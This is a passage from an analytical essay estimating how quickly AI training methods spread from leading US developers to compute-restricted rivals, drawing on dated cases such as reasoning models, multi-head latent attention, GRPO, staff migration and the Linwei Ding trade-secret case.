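If distillation reduces the compute a restricted developer needs by a factor of d, the measured gap is g^τ / (u × d), where u again stands for the developer's own inventions. The measured gap in the worked example is 0.39. With u = 1 and d = 3, the gap in methods alone is 1.2, which at g = 3 corresponds to a diffusion lag of less than two months. With d = 5, the gap in methods is 1.9 and the lag is about seven months. Both values of d fit Epoch AI's "several-fold", so we can't tell from the lag between models alone whether diffusion is very fast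 or moderately slow.

An efficiency surplus from distillation also disappears at the frontier. A weaker model can improve with little compute by imitating a stronger one because someone else has already done the work of finding out what good answers look like. Once it matches the best model it can imitate, it has no stronger outputs to learn from, and its developer must do all of that work to go further. Epoch AI adds that developers probably can't get broad reasoning ability from imitation alone, and will still need large-scale reinforcement learning.

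Suppose a restricted developer has methods as good as the leader's and a tenth of its compute, and distillation makes that compute three times as effective. Its models are about five months behind. If it then received enough chips to match the leader, its models would end up roughly level with the leader's, because distillation would stop helping once they caught up. Treating the threefold gain as ordinary efficiency would wrongly predict a lead of almost five months. The developer might still do slightly better on some tasks by learning from several companies' models, which have different strengths. But it would need better methods of its own to take a general lead with equal compute.

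## Timing the spread through papers, open weights and reconstruction

The lag between models is about as consistent with an average diffusion lag of two months as with one of seven months, so an analyst also needs to date the spread of particular methods. Papers, open weights and products leave a public record of that spread, but it is usually incomplete.

### Five dates and the ones usually missing

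An innovation's journey has five useful dates:

1. First internal use, when a developer gets the method working.
2. First outside sign, when a news report, demonstration or product shows that something new is possible.
3. Full description, when a paper, code or weights contain enough detail to copy the method.
4. First working copy, when another developer gets it working.
5. General adoption, when most comparable developers use it.

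The diffusion lag runs from the first date to the fourth. Companies seldom reveal when they first used a method, so analysts usually start counting when a product or paper appears, which makes the lag look too short. They also rarely know when a follower got its copy working. They use the date when it released a model instead, which makes the lag look too long. If the leader used the method for h₁ months before outsiders saw any sign of it, and the follower had a working copy for h₂ months before releasing it, then:

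diffusion lag = (follower's release − first outside sign) + h₁ − h₂

The two errors cancel if both developers wait equally long. A developer trying to catch up has more reason to release immediately, so h₁ is probably larger than h₂ and the measured lag is usually too short.

A list of known cases also leaves out methods that nobody outside the leading developers has discovered. Suppose leaders developed ten methods a year ago. Followers copied six of them after an average of six months, and the other four are still secret. An analyst who averages the known cases gets six months, but the true average is at least 8.4 months, because the four secret methods will each have taken at least twelve months to spread.

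The date when open models generally adopted a method is easy to find, but it can be misread as the date when developers understood it. A developer may understand a method and not use it because its own design works or its next training run is months away.

### Reasoning models, scaling laws and protein folding

News reports in November 2023 described a secret OpenAI project called Q*. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek's lag was therefore four months counting from o1's release, or 14 months counting from the Q* reports. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, Buck treats the ten months between the reports and o1's release as time when OpenAI kept the capability secret, and notes that Q* may have existed before the reports.

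The diffusion lag was probably between four and 14 months. Q* in 2023 may have been an early experiment that did little for the efficiency of OpenAI's models, so 14 months could overstate how long OpenAI benefited alone. The four-month figure leaves out all of OpenAI's private use. DeepSeek was also well prepared, having published its own reinforcement learning method seven months before o1 appeared, so R1 is partly independent work.

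R1 also spread quickly because DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had, whereas developers usually can't adopt a new architecture until they train a new base model. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* dates R1's base model, V3, to December 2024, one month before R1. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost less than $300,000.

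Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But Anthropic's rate of progress did not rise until late 2025, and nostalgebraist attributed that rise to large-scale reinforcement learning. If both accounts are right, Anthropic first had a working copy about a year before the method made much difference to its models.

DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws in March 2022. Developers can use them to decide how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, and they implied that most developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this before DeepMind published. Nobody has said when they learned it, so an analyst can't calculate how long other developers lacked it. After publication, anyone could apply the result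 in their next training run. The case also suggests that a secret shared by several companies is fragile, since any one of them can publish it.

RoseTTAFold is the best-documented attempt to rebuild a method from its results. A university team built it as a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results on 30 November 2020, the team released RoseTTAFold in June 2021, and DeepMind published its method and code on 15 July 2021. According to Epoch AI, the team knew some features of AlphaFold 2's design, such as its use of attention on sets of related protein sequences, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Baek (2021) reports that the team tried many ways to pass information between parts of the network because it had no published method to follow.

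RoseTTAFold, the copy produced after about seven months, was close to AlphaFold 2 but inferior. It scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute, which may explain part of the difference, but guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient program. DeepMind's paper then gave everyone the remaining details at once.

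### Multi-head latent attention

Restricted developers usually publish their inventions, so the dates are easier to find. Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, is DeepSeek's best-known architectural idea.

When a model writes text, each attention layer relates the newest token to every earlier one. For each earlier token, it uses a list of numbers called a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and another called a value, which carries the information to pass on. The system stores both in a cache to avoid recalculating them. Each layer has many attention heads, which weigh the earlier tokens differently, and in the classic design each head has its own keys and values. If there are n heads and each key and value contains d numbers, the cache grows by 2 × n × d numbers per layer for every token.

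MLA stores one short list of numbers, c, in place of all these keys and values. The layer calculates c from the token's internal representation x with a compressing matrix D. It can then recover the key and value for head i with two more matrices:

c = Dx, kᵢ = Kᵢc, vᵢ = Vᵢc

Training adjusts the matrices so that c retains the information the heads use. When the layer generates text, it measures relevance by taking the dot product of the newest token's query, qᵢ, with each key, Kᵢc. Because qᵢ · (Kᵢc) equals (Kᵢᵀqᵢ) · c, the layer can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored c, without rebuilding the keys.

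A classic layer with 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and each value stores 32,768 numbers for each token. If c has 512 numbers and the layer keeps another 64 for the token's position, it stores only 576. Grouped-query attention, the most common alternative, saves memory by making several heads share the same keys and values.

DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024 and cut the cache's memory use by more than 93%. Azhar and Petrovic write in an essay published by Huxiu that the method reached Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 within about a year, but the release dates show longer gaps. *Kimi K2* (2025) appeared in July 2025, 14 months after V2. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) places GLM-5 and Ling-2.5 in early 2026, about 21 months after V2. Smaller models may have used MLA sooner.

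These delays are poor evidence that knowledge spread slowly. Z.ai continued to use grouped-query attention in GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, long after DeepSeek had published MLA and released models that used it. GLM-5 then used both MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek had released only about five months earlier. Z.ai could presumably have adopted MLA just as soon after its release if it had wanted to.

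American developers have been slower to adopt MLA. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts MLA or a close variant in 36 of 138 open models. Most of the 36 are Chinese, and others come from developers such as France's Mistral. Only two, Instella-MoE and Ember-1, appear to be American, and Ember-1 inherits its entire architecture from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Most American open models use grouped-query attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use MLA.

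MLA should also get little weight in an average lag for training efficiency, because it mainly saves memory when a model generates text. This helps a developer serve users and speeds up reinforcement learning, but does much less for ordinary pre-training.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning works better if it compares each reward with the model's usual reward on that task. Proximal policy optimisation, the older standard method, trains a second model to predict this usual reward, and the second model is often about as large as the first.

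DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, needs no second model. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a limit on how much each step can change it. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, no attempt is better than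 average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer who has the formula therefore still needs a large supply of problems at the right difficulty.

DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and used it to train R1 about 11 months later. Hugging Face reported in October 2025 that Meta's researchers had built on GRPO in their Code World Model. The report also quoted Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, who credited GRPO with speeding up reinforcement learning research at most US laboratories. Tworek's remark is good evidence that ideas also spread from compute-restricted developers to leading ones, since OpenAI had less to gain than DeepSeek from exaggerating DeepSeek's influence. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's models use GRPO.

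Other American developers have borrowed more openly. Weijin Research (2026) reports in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* that Thinking Machines Lab based part of Inkling's architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and began the model's reinforcement learning stage by training it on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that Arcee, a start-up, drew on work by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

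Jin and colleagues found that company researchers in the US and China refer to models from both countries in their papers, with only a modest preference for domestic ones, but that US patents almost never mention Chinese models. They suspect that legal and political caution discourages companies from naming Chinese models in patents, so patent counts probably understate American use of them.

### What products, weights and papers reveal

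A product shows other laboratories that a goal is reachable, and they then put effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to breaking the four-minute mile. However, a product reveals little about which of many possible methods worked, and the RoseTTAFold team had to find that out by experiment.

Open weights reveal the architecture exactly, and other developers can start using them immediately. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes software that, on the day Moonshot posted the weights, could run K3 and continue its reinforcement learning. The programmers had worked with Moonshot and Nvidia beforehand.

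Weights don't reveal the training data, and the documents released with them may not either. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights in July 2026, but Willison (*Inkling*, 2026) found almost nothing of interest in the training data documentation.

A paper explains the idea and sometimes gives much of the training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is unusually detailed. It gives the number and size of the layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the stages at which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts. It also describes two tricks that stopped training from becoming unstable, although DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why they work. One uses a slightly older version of the model to select which groups of parameters process each token. A competitor might need many failed runs to discover such a trick on its own.

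The report is much vaguer about data. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens but names only broad categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. This is a serious omission for anyone copying the model, because better data improved efficiency more than better model design did in Patel and Han's experiment. Even the most open developers may therefore be withholding the more valuable part of what they know.

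Moonshot also disclosed a great deal about Kimi K3. Its 47-page technical report has sections on data, scaling experiments, reinforcement learning and infrastructure, according to Diogenes's notes on the report, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot trained nine specialist models for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort and combined them into one. It also released six software projects under permissive licences, including the system in which K3 practised tasks on simulated computers. K3's weights have a more restrictive licence than these projects.

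### Whose methods Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 use

Both models combine inventions from several companies and countries. DeepSeek took its method for merging its own specialist models partly from a 2025 publication by Thinking Machines Lab, which later borrowed from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek also capped certain values inside the network to keep training stable, a technique it credits to OpenAI. OpenAI had published the technique with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, eight months before V4.

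K3's remaining full attention layers combine DeepSeek's MLA with a gate that Alibaba's researchers published. The gate adjusts how much of each layer's output passes on. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that in the original experiments the gate reduced the share of attention wasted on a text's first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

K3 also compresses data before sending it to its groups of parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka considers this design essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists Nemotron 3 Ultra as added on 4 June, six weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could hardly have trained K3 in that time, so it must have learned of the design earlier or developed it independently. The time between the two dates is therefore a poor measure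 of how long the idea took to spread.

Both developers also use Muon, an optimiser published in 2024. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in April 2026. *Dion3* (2026) explains why a published optimiser can be hard to use at scale. Muon needs whole matrices of parameters, but developers usually split these among many chips. Moonshot's software happened to store matrices in a way that suited Muon, and most of the matrices in its model were small. Later versions of that software store them differently. DeepSeek had to design its own scheme for distributing the matrices.

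Publication can also come well before an idea is ready for a large model. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections, an earlier published method for widening the path between layers, often made training unstable in deep networks. It fixed this by requiring the matrix that mixes the parallel streams of information to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one. These restrictions prevent the matrix from amplifying the signal as it passes through many layers.

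Inventors face similar delays with their own ideas. Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, in October 2025. Nine months later it released K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses the same kind of attention. In between, Moonshot found that limiting how quickly these attention layers forget earlier text kept the numbers in their calculations small enough for the chips' fastest circuits. Diogenes credits this small change with a roughly tenfold improvement in how well the layers use the hardware. A competitor that had read only the Kimi Linear paper would have had to find the change itself.

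According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), better architecture, training and data together made K3's scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. This is close to the estimates that pre-training efficiency at the frontier triples each year, so Moonshot seems to be improving about as fast as the leaders, however far behind them it is.

### The dated cases

The table counts from the first public sign of each innovation to a dated use by another developer. That use isn't necessarily the first.

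| Innovation and inventor | First internal use | First outside sign | Full description | Dated use by another developer | Months from sign to use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, OpenAI | By November 2023 | November 2023 (reports), September 2024 (product) | None from OpenAI by January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 14 from reports, 4 from product | Buck; Raschka |
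| Chinchilla scaling laws, DeepMind and others | Before publication, date unknown | March 2022 | March 2022 | Undated | Unknown | Buck |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind | By November 2020 | November 2020 | July 2021 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | About 7, inferior copy | Epoch AI; Baek |
| GRPO, DeepSeek | Unknown | February 2024 | February 2024 | Meta's Code World Model, by October 2025 | At most 20 | Hugging Face |
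| MLA, DeepSeek | Unknown | May 2024 | May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 | Huxiu; *Kimi K2* |
| Capped values in training, OpenAI | Unknown | August 2025 | August 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 8 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Unknown | September 2025 | September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 | Raschka; Raschka |

Better-documented innovations do not always spread faster. DeepSeek took four months to respond to a reasoning model whose makers had explained very little, while Moonshot took 14 months to release a large model using MLA, an attention method that had been fully published. A follower's motivation and the timing of its next model can matter as much as how much information it has. Reasoning was an obvious leap in capability, whereas MLA was one of several ways to save memory.

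Developers may also be getting faster at adopting new architectural ideas. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Motif-3-Beta, a South Korean model that uses DeepSeek's restricted hyper-connections and appeared about three months after V4. Raschka also notes that Moonshot replaced the MLA layers in K3 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention layers just over three months after releasing K3's weights. The short interval suggests that Moonshot modified an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. If more developers can do this, they will be able to adopt architectural ideas without waiting for their next base model.

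### Secrecy and closed models

Leading developers can slow this route by disclosing less about their methods and keeping models to themselves. Buck notes that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Buck expects this to reverse if one company gets far enough ahead, for example because its AI systems speed up its research. Companies may also sell applications that hide what the underlying model does, so that even released products reveal less.

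Withholding a model increases h₁, the part of the lag that outsiders can't measure. If a leader keeps a method private for an extra six months and DeepSeek still copies it four months after release, the diffusion lag rises by six months while the measured lag stays at four months. Diffusion could therefore look as fast as ever in the public record while the leaders' advantage grows.

Openness is also uneven among the companies that have spread the most knowledge. Epoch AI says Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing many others. The essay on Huxiu describes ByteDance as the main exception to Chinese openness, but ByteDance has released verl, a widely used set of tools for reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Meta seemed to be retreating from open weights, but by October it had released Muse Spark Open.

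If Chinese developers close more of their models, the algorithmic gap could widen or narrow. Each company would keep more of its own inventions from the American leaders, which would raise u, the efficiency it gains from methods the leaders lack. But Chinese companies would also learn less from one another. For a company such as Moonshot, which built K3 partly from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's ideas, the second effect could easily be larger.

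Chinese law may add another delay. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. MLA, GRPO and the published parts of K3 would therefore stay available. The controls could slow the spread of new Chinese methods to American developers, depending on how quickly officials issue licences. They wouldn't restrict what Chinese developers learn from abroad.

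### A range for the lag

When followers seem to have wanted a method promptly, they took four to eight months from the first product or publication. The 14 to 21 months for MLA are better evidence of what followers preferred than of what they knew, and the 20 months for GRPO are only an upper limit.

To get the full diffusion lag, an analyst must add the time the leader used an innovation privately and subtract the time the follower did. The net addition could be close to zero when a developer publishes quickly, and was perhaps as much as ten months for reasoning models. Zero to six months is a reasonable allowance for an ordinary innovation, given that GPT-4 was released seven months after pre-training and releases have been faster since. Adding this allowance gives a full lag of four to 14 months, with a central estimate of about eight. The allowance is a judgement, because companies don't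 publish the dates needed to test it.

| Diffusion lag | Algorithmic gap at g = 3 | Algorithmic gap at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 14 months | 3.6 | 15 |

The capability lag gives some reason to favour the lower half of the range. In the earlier example of a developer six months behind with a tenth of the compute, the measured algorithmic gap was 0.39 at g = 3. Distillation and the developer's own inventions would have to make up a factor of 3.7 if its methods were four months old, 5.4 at eight months and 9.3 at 14 months. Judging by Epoch AI's estimate, distillation alone probably can't save a factor of 9.3, so an average lag of 14 months would require Chinese developers to have valuable methods of their own that the leaders have not copied.

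## Timing the spread through staff moves, conversation and theft

Methods that leading developers keep secret can still reach a restricted developer through new hires, conversation or theft. These routes leave little public record, so an analyst has to use indirect evidence to estimate how long the methods take to spread.

### What makes an insight easy to carry

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers training, as well as ways to run finished models more cheaply or get better answers from them. It excludes model weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

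An engineer can explain some insights, such as a tuning trick, in a few sentences. Others, such as a complete training pipeline, may need tens of thousands of lines of code, and some exist only as experts' skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of an insight, which the table lists. The first four affect how easily outsiders can get the insight, and the last two affect how much it is worth to them.

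| Property | What it covers | Likely effect on the diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information the insight contains | A short idea can spread in one conversation |
| Access | How many employees need it for their work | More people can leave with it or leak it |
| Medium | Whether it is in code, documents, weights or memory | Unwritten skill usually moves only when a person does |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from a product | Imitation can start on the release date |
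| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and hardware | A method built for one type of chip needs adapting |
| Shelf life | How soon others find it or something better replaces it | A short life reduces the gain from learning it late |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism used in nearly all current language models, for example, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Some of the largest efficiency gains may therefore spread fastest. Better data, which Patel and Han found more valuable than better model design, may be an exception, because a data recipe can involve so many small decisions that no single employee knows them all.

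RAND consulted 20 experts on AI and security around a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten separately. They judged which kinds of attack were feasible for five levels of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They rated attacks through people as highly feasible at every level. They also worried that employees might reveal secrets by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences.

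These ratings describe what attackers could do, not how often they succeed. Someone who gets an employee to talk may learn nothing useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also don't estimate how much any particular theft would be worth. Their findings make a lag of a few months plausible for a compact secret, but don't show that secrets usually spread that fast.

### What inside access is worth

Buck and Anders, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guess that a job at a frontier AI company would give Buck about as much useful information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That view of the future would include rumours as well as published work. The guess is close to the median view of the company staff Buck had asked, but nobody has done a proper survey.

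If leaders' methods took 2.5 months to spread, the algorithmic gap would be only a factor of 1.3 at g = 3 and 1.6 at g = 10. However, the 2.5-month estimate is for information that helps make AI safe. Buck and Anders consider algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge for that purpose, and they give little weight to secret data mixes. A method that halves the cost of training might be irrelevant to safety but very valuable to DeepSeek.

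The estimate also compares an employee with Buck, an unusually well-informed outsider who talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time. Some have volunteered what seemed to be important secrets. An engineer in Beijing probably hears less. Even an employee doesn't learn everything, because companies restrict some information internally and competitors keep their own secrets. Buck and Anders think that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive.

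Adding Epoch AI's three months for training a new model raises the lag to 5.5 months and the algorithmic gap to 1.7 at g = 3 or 2.9 at g = 10.

Important ideas can also fail to spread through gossip. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the training method behind o1. If so, a valuable idea that takes only a few sentences to describe had not reached companies whose staff often know one another.

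Insiders also learn what doesn't work. Buck and Anders believe OpenAI's staff knew long before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A competitor that learned this could avoid wasting compute on the same experiments. But outsiders can't see such knowledge in a finished model, so they can rarely tell when it spread.

### Where researchers go

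Most top Chinese AI researchers who work in the United States seem to stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

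The ten who went to China have been unusually influential, so counting departures understates what China gained. Two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. Much of what a doctoral student learns at a university is published, so Yang's career is better evidence of skill moving to China than of company secrets moving there.

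Studies of DeepSeek seem to show a different pattern. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in 2025 that 49 of DeepSeek's researchers, or 24.3%, had at some point been affiliated with a US institution. Nine of the 49 had stayed in the US for at least five years, and only three of those nine still had a US affiliation. In an update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart (2026) counted 80 contributors who had had a US affiliation at some point. They were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

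The results are compatible because the studies sampled people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people working in the US and followed them forward. The DeepSeek studies started with people who had contributed to a Chinese company's research, so their samples were bound to include many who had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for estimating how often people leave the US, while the DeepSeek studies' method is better for learning where one company's staff gained their experience.

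Neither approach isolates people who worked on frontier models at leading US developers. For example, a researcher who left an American university in 2018 could not have known how OpenAI would train o1. The 2025 study found that about three-quarters of DeepSeek's researchers had never had a US affiliation, so most of them became capable researchers without working or studying in the US.

Even if few researchers leave each year, they could spread knowledge steadily. If ten in 100 researchers move to China over six years, about 1.7% leave each year. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 27% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 had first degrees from China. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading US developer have broad access to its methods. If all three figures applied to one company, between four and five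 employees with this access would move to China each year, or about one every two and a half months.

The true number could be much lower. Half of the ten returnees became professors, and employees of frontier companies may have stronger reasons to stay in the US than academics do. Changing employers is also usually legal, and someone who moves may respect every confidentiality agreement.

American efforts to prevent theft could even speed up the spread of skill if they lead some experienced researchers to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of electronic devices and prosecutions that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

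More Chinese researchers seem to be staying in China from the start. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the top conference authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022. If fewer researchers go to the US, fewer can later return with knowledge from its companies, and staff moves may become a less important route.

### How quickly a mover's knowledge goes stale

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that algorithmic secrets are often just a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads to new employers, including in other countries (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A person can't memorise a large codebase, but someone who helped write it can rebuild parts of it faster because they remember which designs failed.

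Specific methods lose value as the leader improves. Suppose a departing employee knows all of the leader's methods. At g = 3, those methods are half as efficient as the leader's newest ones after 7.6 months. At g = 27, the rate in the earlier example of faster research, this takes only 2.5 months. General skill probably stays useful for longer. An engineer who can tell why a large training run has become unstable can apply that skill to later models.

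Regular hiring can keep a restricted developer's knowledge fairly current. Suppose it hires one well-informed person from a leader each year and needs three months to put that person's knowledge to use. Its methods are three months old when it starts using that knowledge and 15 months old just before it can use the next hire's. The average lag is nine months. At g = 3, the algorithmic gap grows from 1.3 to 3.9 over the year and then falls back.

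This example assumes that one person knows everything important. That is unlikely at a large company, so the lag in the example is too short. The example also leaves out what the developer learns by other routes, which makes the lag too long.

### Linwei Ding and other thefts

The best-documented theft of AI secrets mainly concerned computing infrastructure. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's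 technology.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. According to the ruling, there was no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Earlier accounts, including Toner's testimony, are therefore out of date where they describe an espionage conviction.

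Ding's theft convictions stand, although he is appealing. Chhabria sentenced him to one year less a day in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The US State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case does not provide a diffusion lag, which would require knowing when a restricted developer first had a working system based on the documents. The stolen software for coordinating chips would raise effective compute by improving algorithmic efficiency, while the stolen chip designs could raise it by adding physical compute. But Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories.

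Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called this theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it stayed out of public view for 22 months, from the first copying to the indictment in March 2024. If a similar theft began in early 2025 and took as long to become public, outsiders would only now be learning of it, and a more skilful thief might never be caught.

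Toner describes another theft that is more relevant to training methods. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. Toner doesn't attribute the theft to China, and nothing in the testimony shows that a restricted developer used the information.

Thieves can also target suppliers. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading US developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. Such a theft could give a follower training data, which even open developers rarely publish.

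### Forecasts of large leaks

Some analysts have expected theft to matter much more than the known cases suggest. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness that within 12 to 24 months, American laboratories would leak to China the key breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. He argued that such secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. If efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, as the essay assumes, that is a lead of two to four years.

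The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in mid-2026, and no theft of such a breakthrough has become public. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Chinese models trail by months. Secrets may have leaked unnoticed, they may have been worth less than he thought, or Chinese developers may have found good methods themselves. DeepSeek's early work on reinforcement learning supports the last explanation.

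Situational Awareness also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. If that were true, the lag would be only the time needed to put the methods to use. If this took three months, the algorithmic gap would be 1.3 at g = 3. In the earlier example of a developer six months behind with a tenth of the compute, the measured gap was 0.39. Distillation and the developer's own inventions would then have to account for a factor of 3.4. That is plausible, so the lag between models doesn't rule out near-total theft.

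Dean makes more specific assumptions about spies: about 0.5% of employees with privileged access at the leading US company leak secrets to China in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. Since Dean expects the number with access to grow from about 1,000 to 2,000, this means about five people leaking in 2024 and 20 in 2026. The 0.5% is based partly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, which is weak evidence about the number at AI companies today.

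Dean nevertheless expects China to stay about six months behind until early 2027, when, in the scenario, it steals the weights of the most advanced US model. These assumptions are consistent if Chinese developers know most of the leaders' methods but lack the compute to match the leaders' models.

Toner takes a more moderate view. In the testimony, Toner describes hacking and disloyal insiders as real threats, but also calls Chinese scientists and engineers genuinely innovative and warns against basing policy on the idea that theft alone explains their progress. Toner doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes. This caution fits the evidence better than a confident claim that theft is negligible or decisive.

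### How tighter security would change the lag

Leaders could slow the spread of secrets by dividing information among smaller groups, which is the central principle of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' security plan. The plan's first levels of protection need little more than ordinary good practice, but the strictest would limit researchers' travel and communication and might require government help.

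Such restrictions could also slow the leader's own research. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% loss of speed would be worth accepting to keep secrets. At g = 3, that loss would reduce annual efficiency growth from 3-fold to 2.7-fold. If tighter security also doubled the diffusion lag from six months to 12, the algorithmic gap would grow from 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold. With a tenfold compute gap, compute's share of the total gap would fall from 81% to 70%.

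### A range for secret methods

When a restricted developer starts using a secret algorithm, outsiders often can't tell whether its engineers invented it, heard about it or stole it. They can still use the residual method, because a stolen algorithm raises efficiency as much as an invented one. But an estimate based on dated cases can be badly wrong if it leaves out undetected theft.

Suppose secret methods normally take 12 months to spread, but a quarter of them spread in three months through undetected theft. If the methods contribute equally to efficiency, the average lag is 9.75 months and the algorithmic gap at g = 10 is 6.5 instead of 10. If half spread through theft, the lag is 7.5 months and the gap is 4.2.

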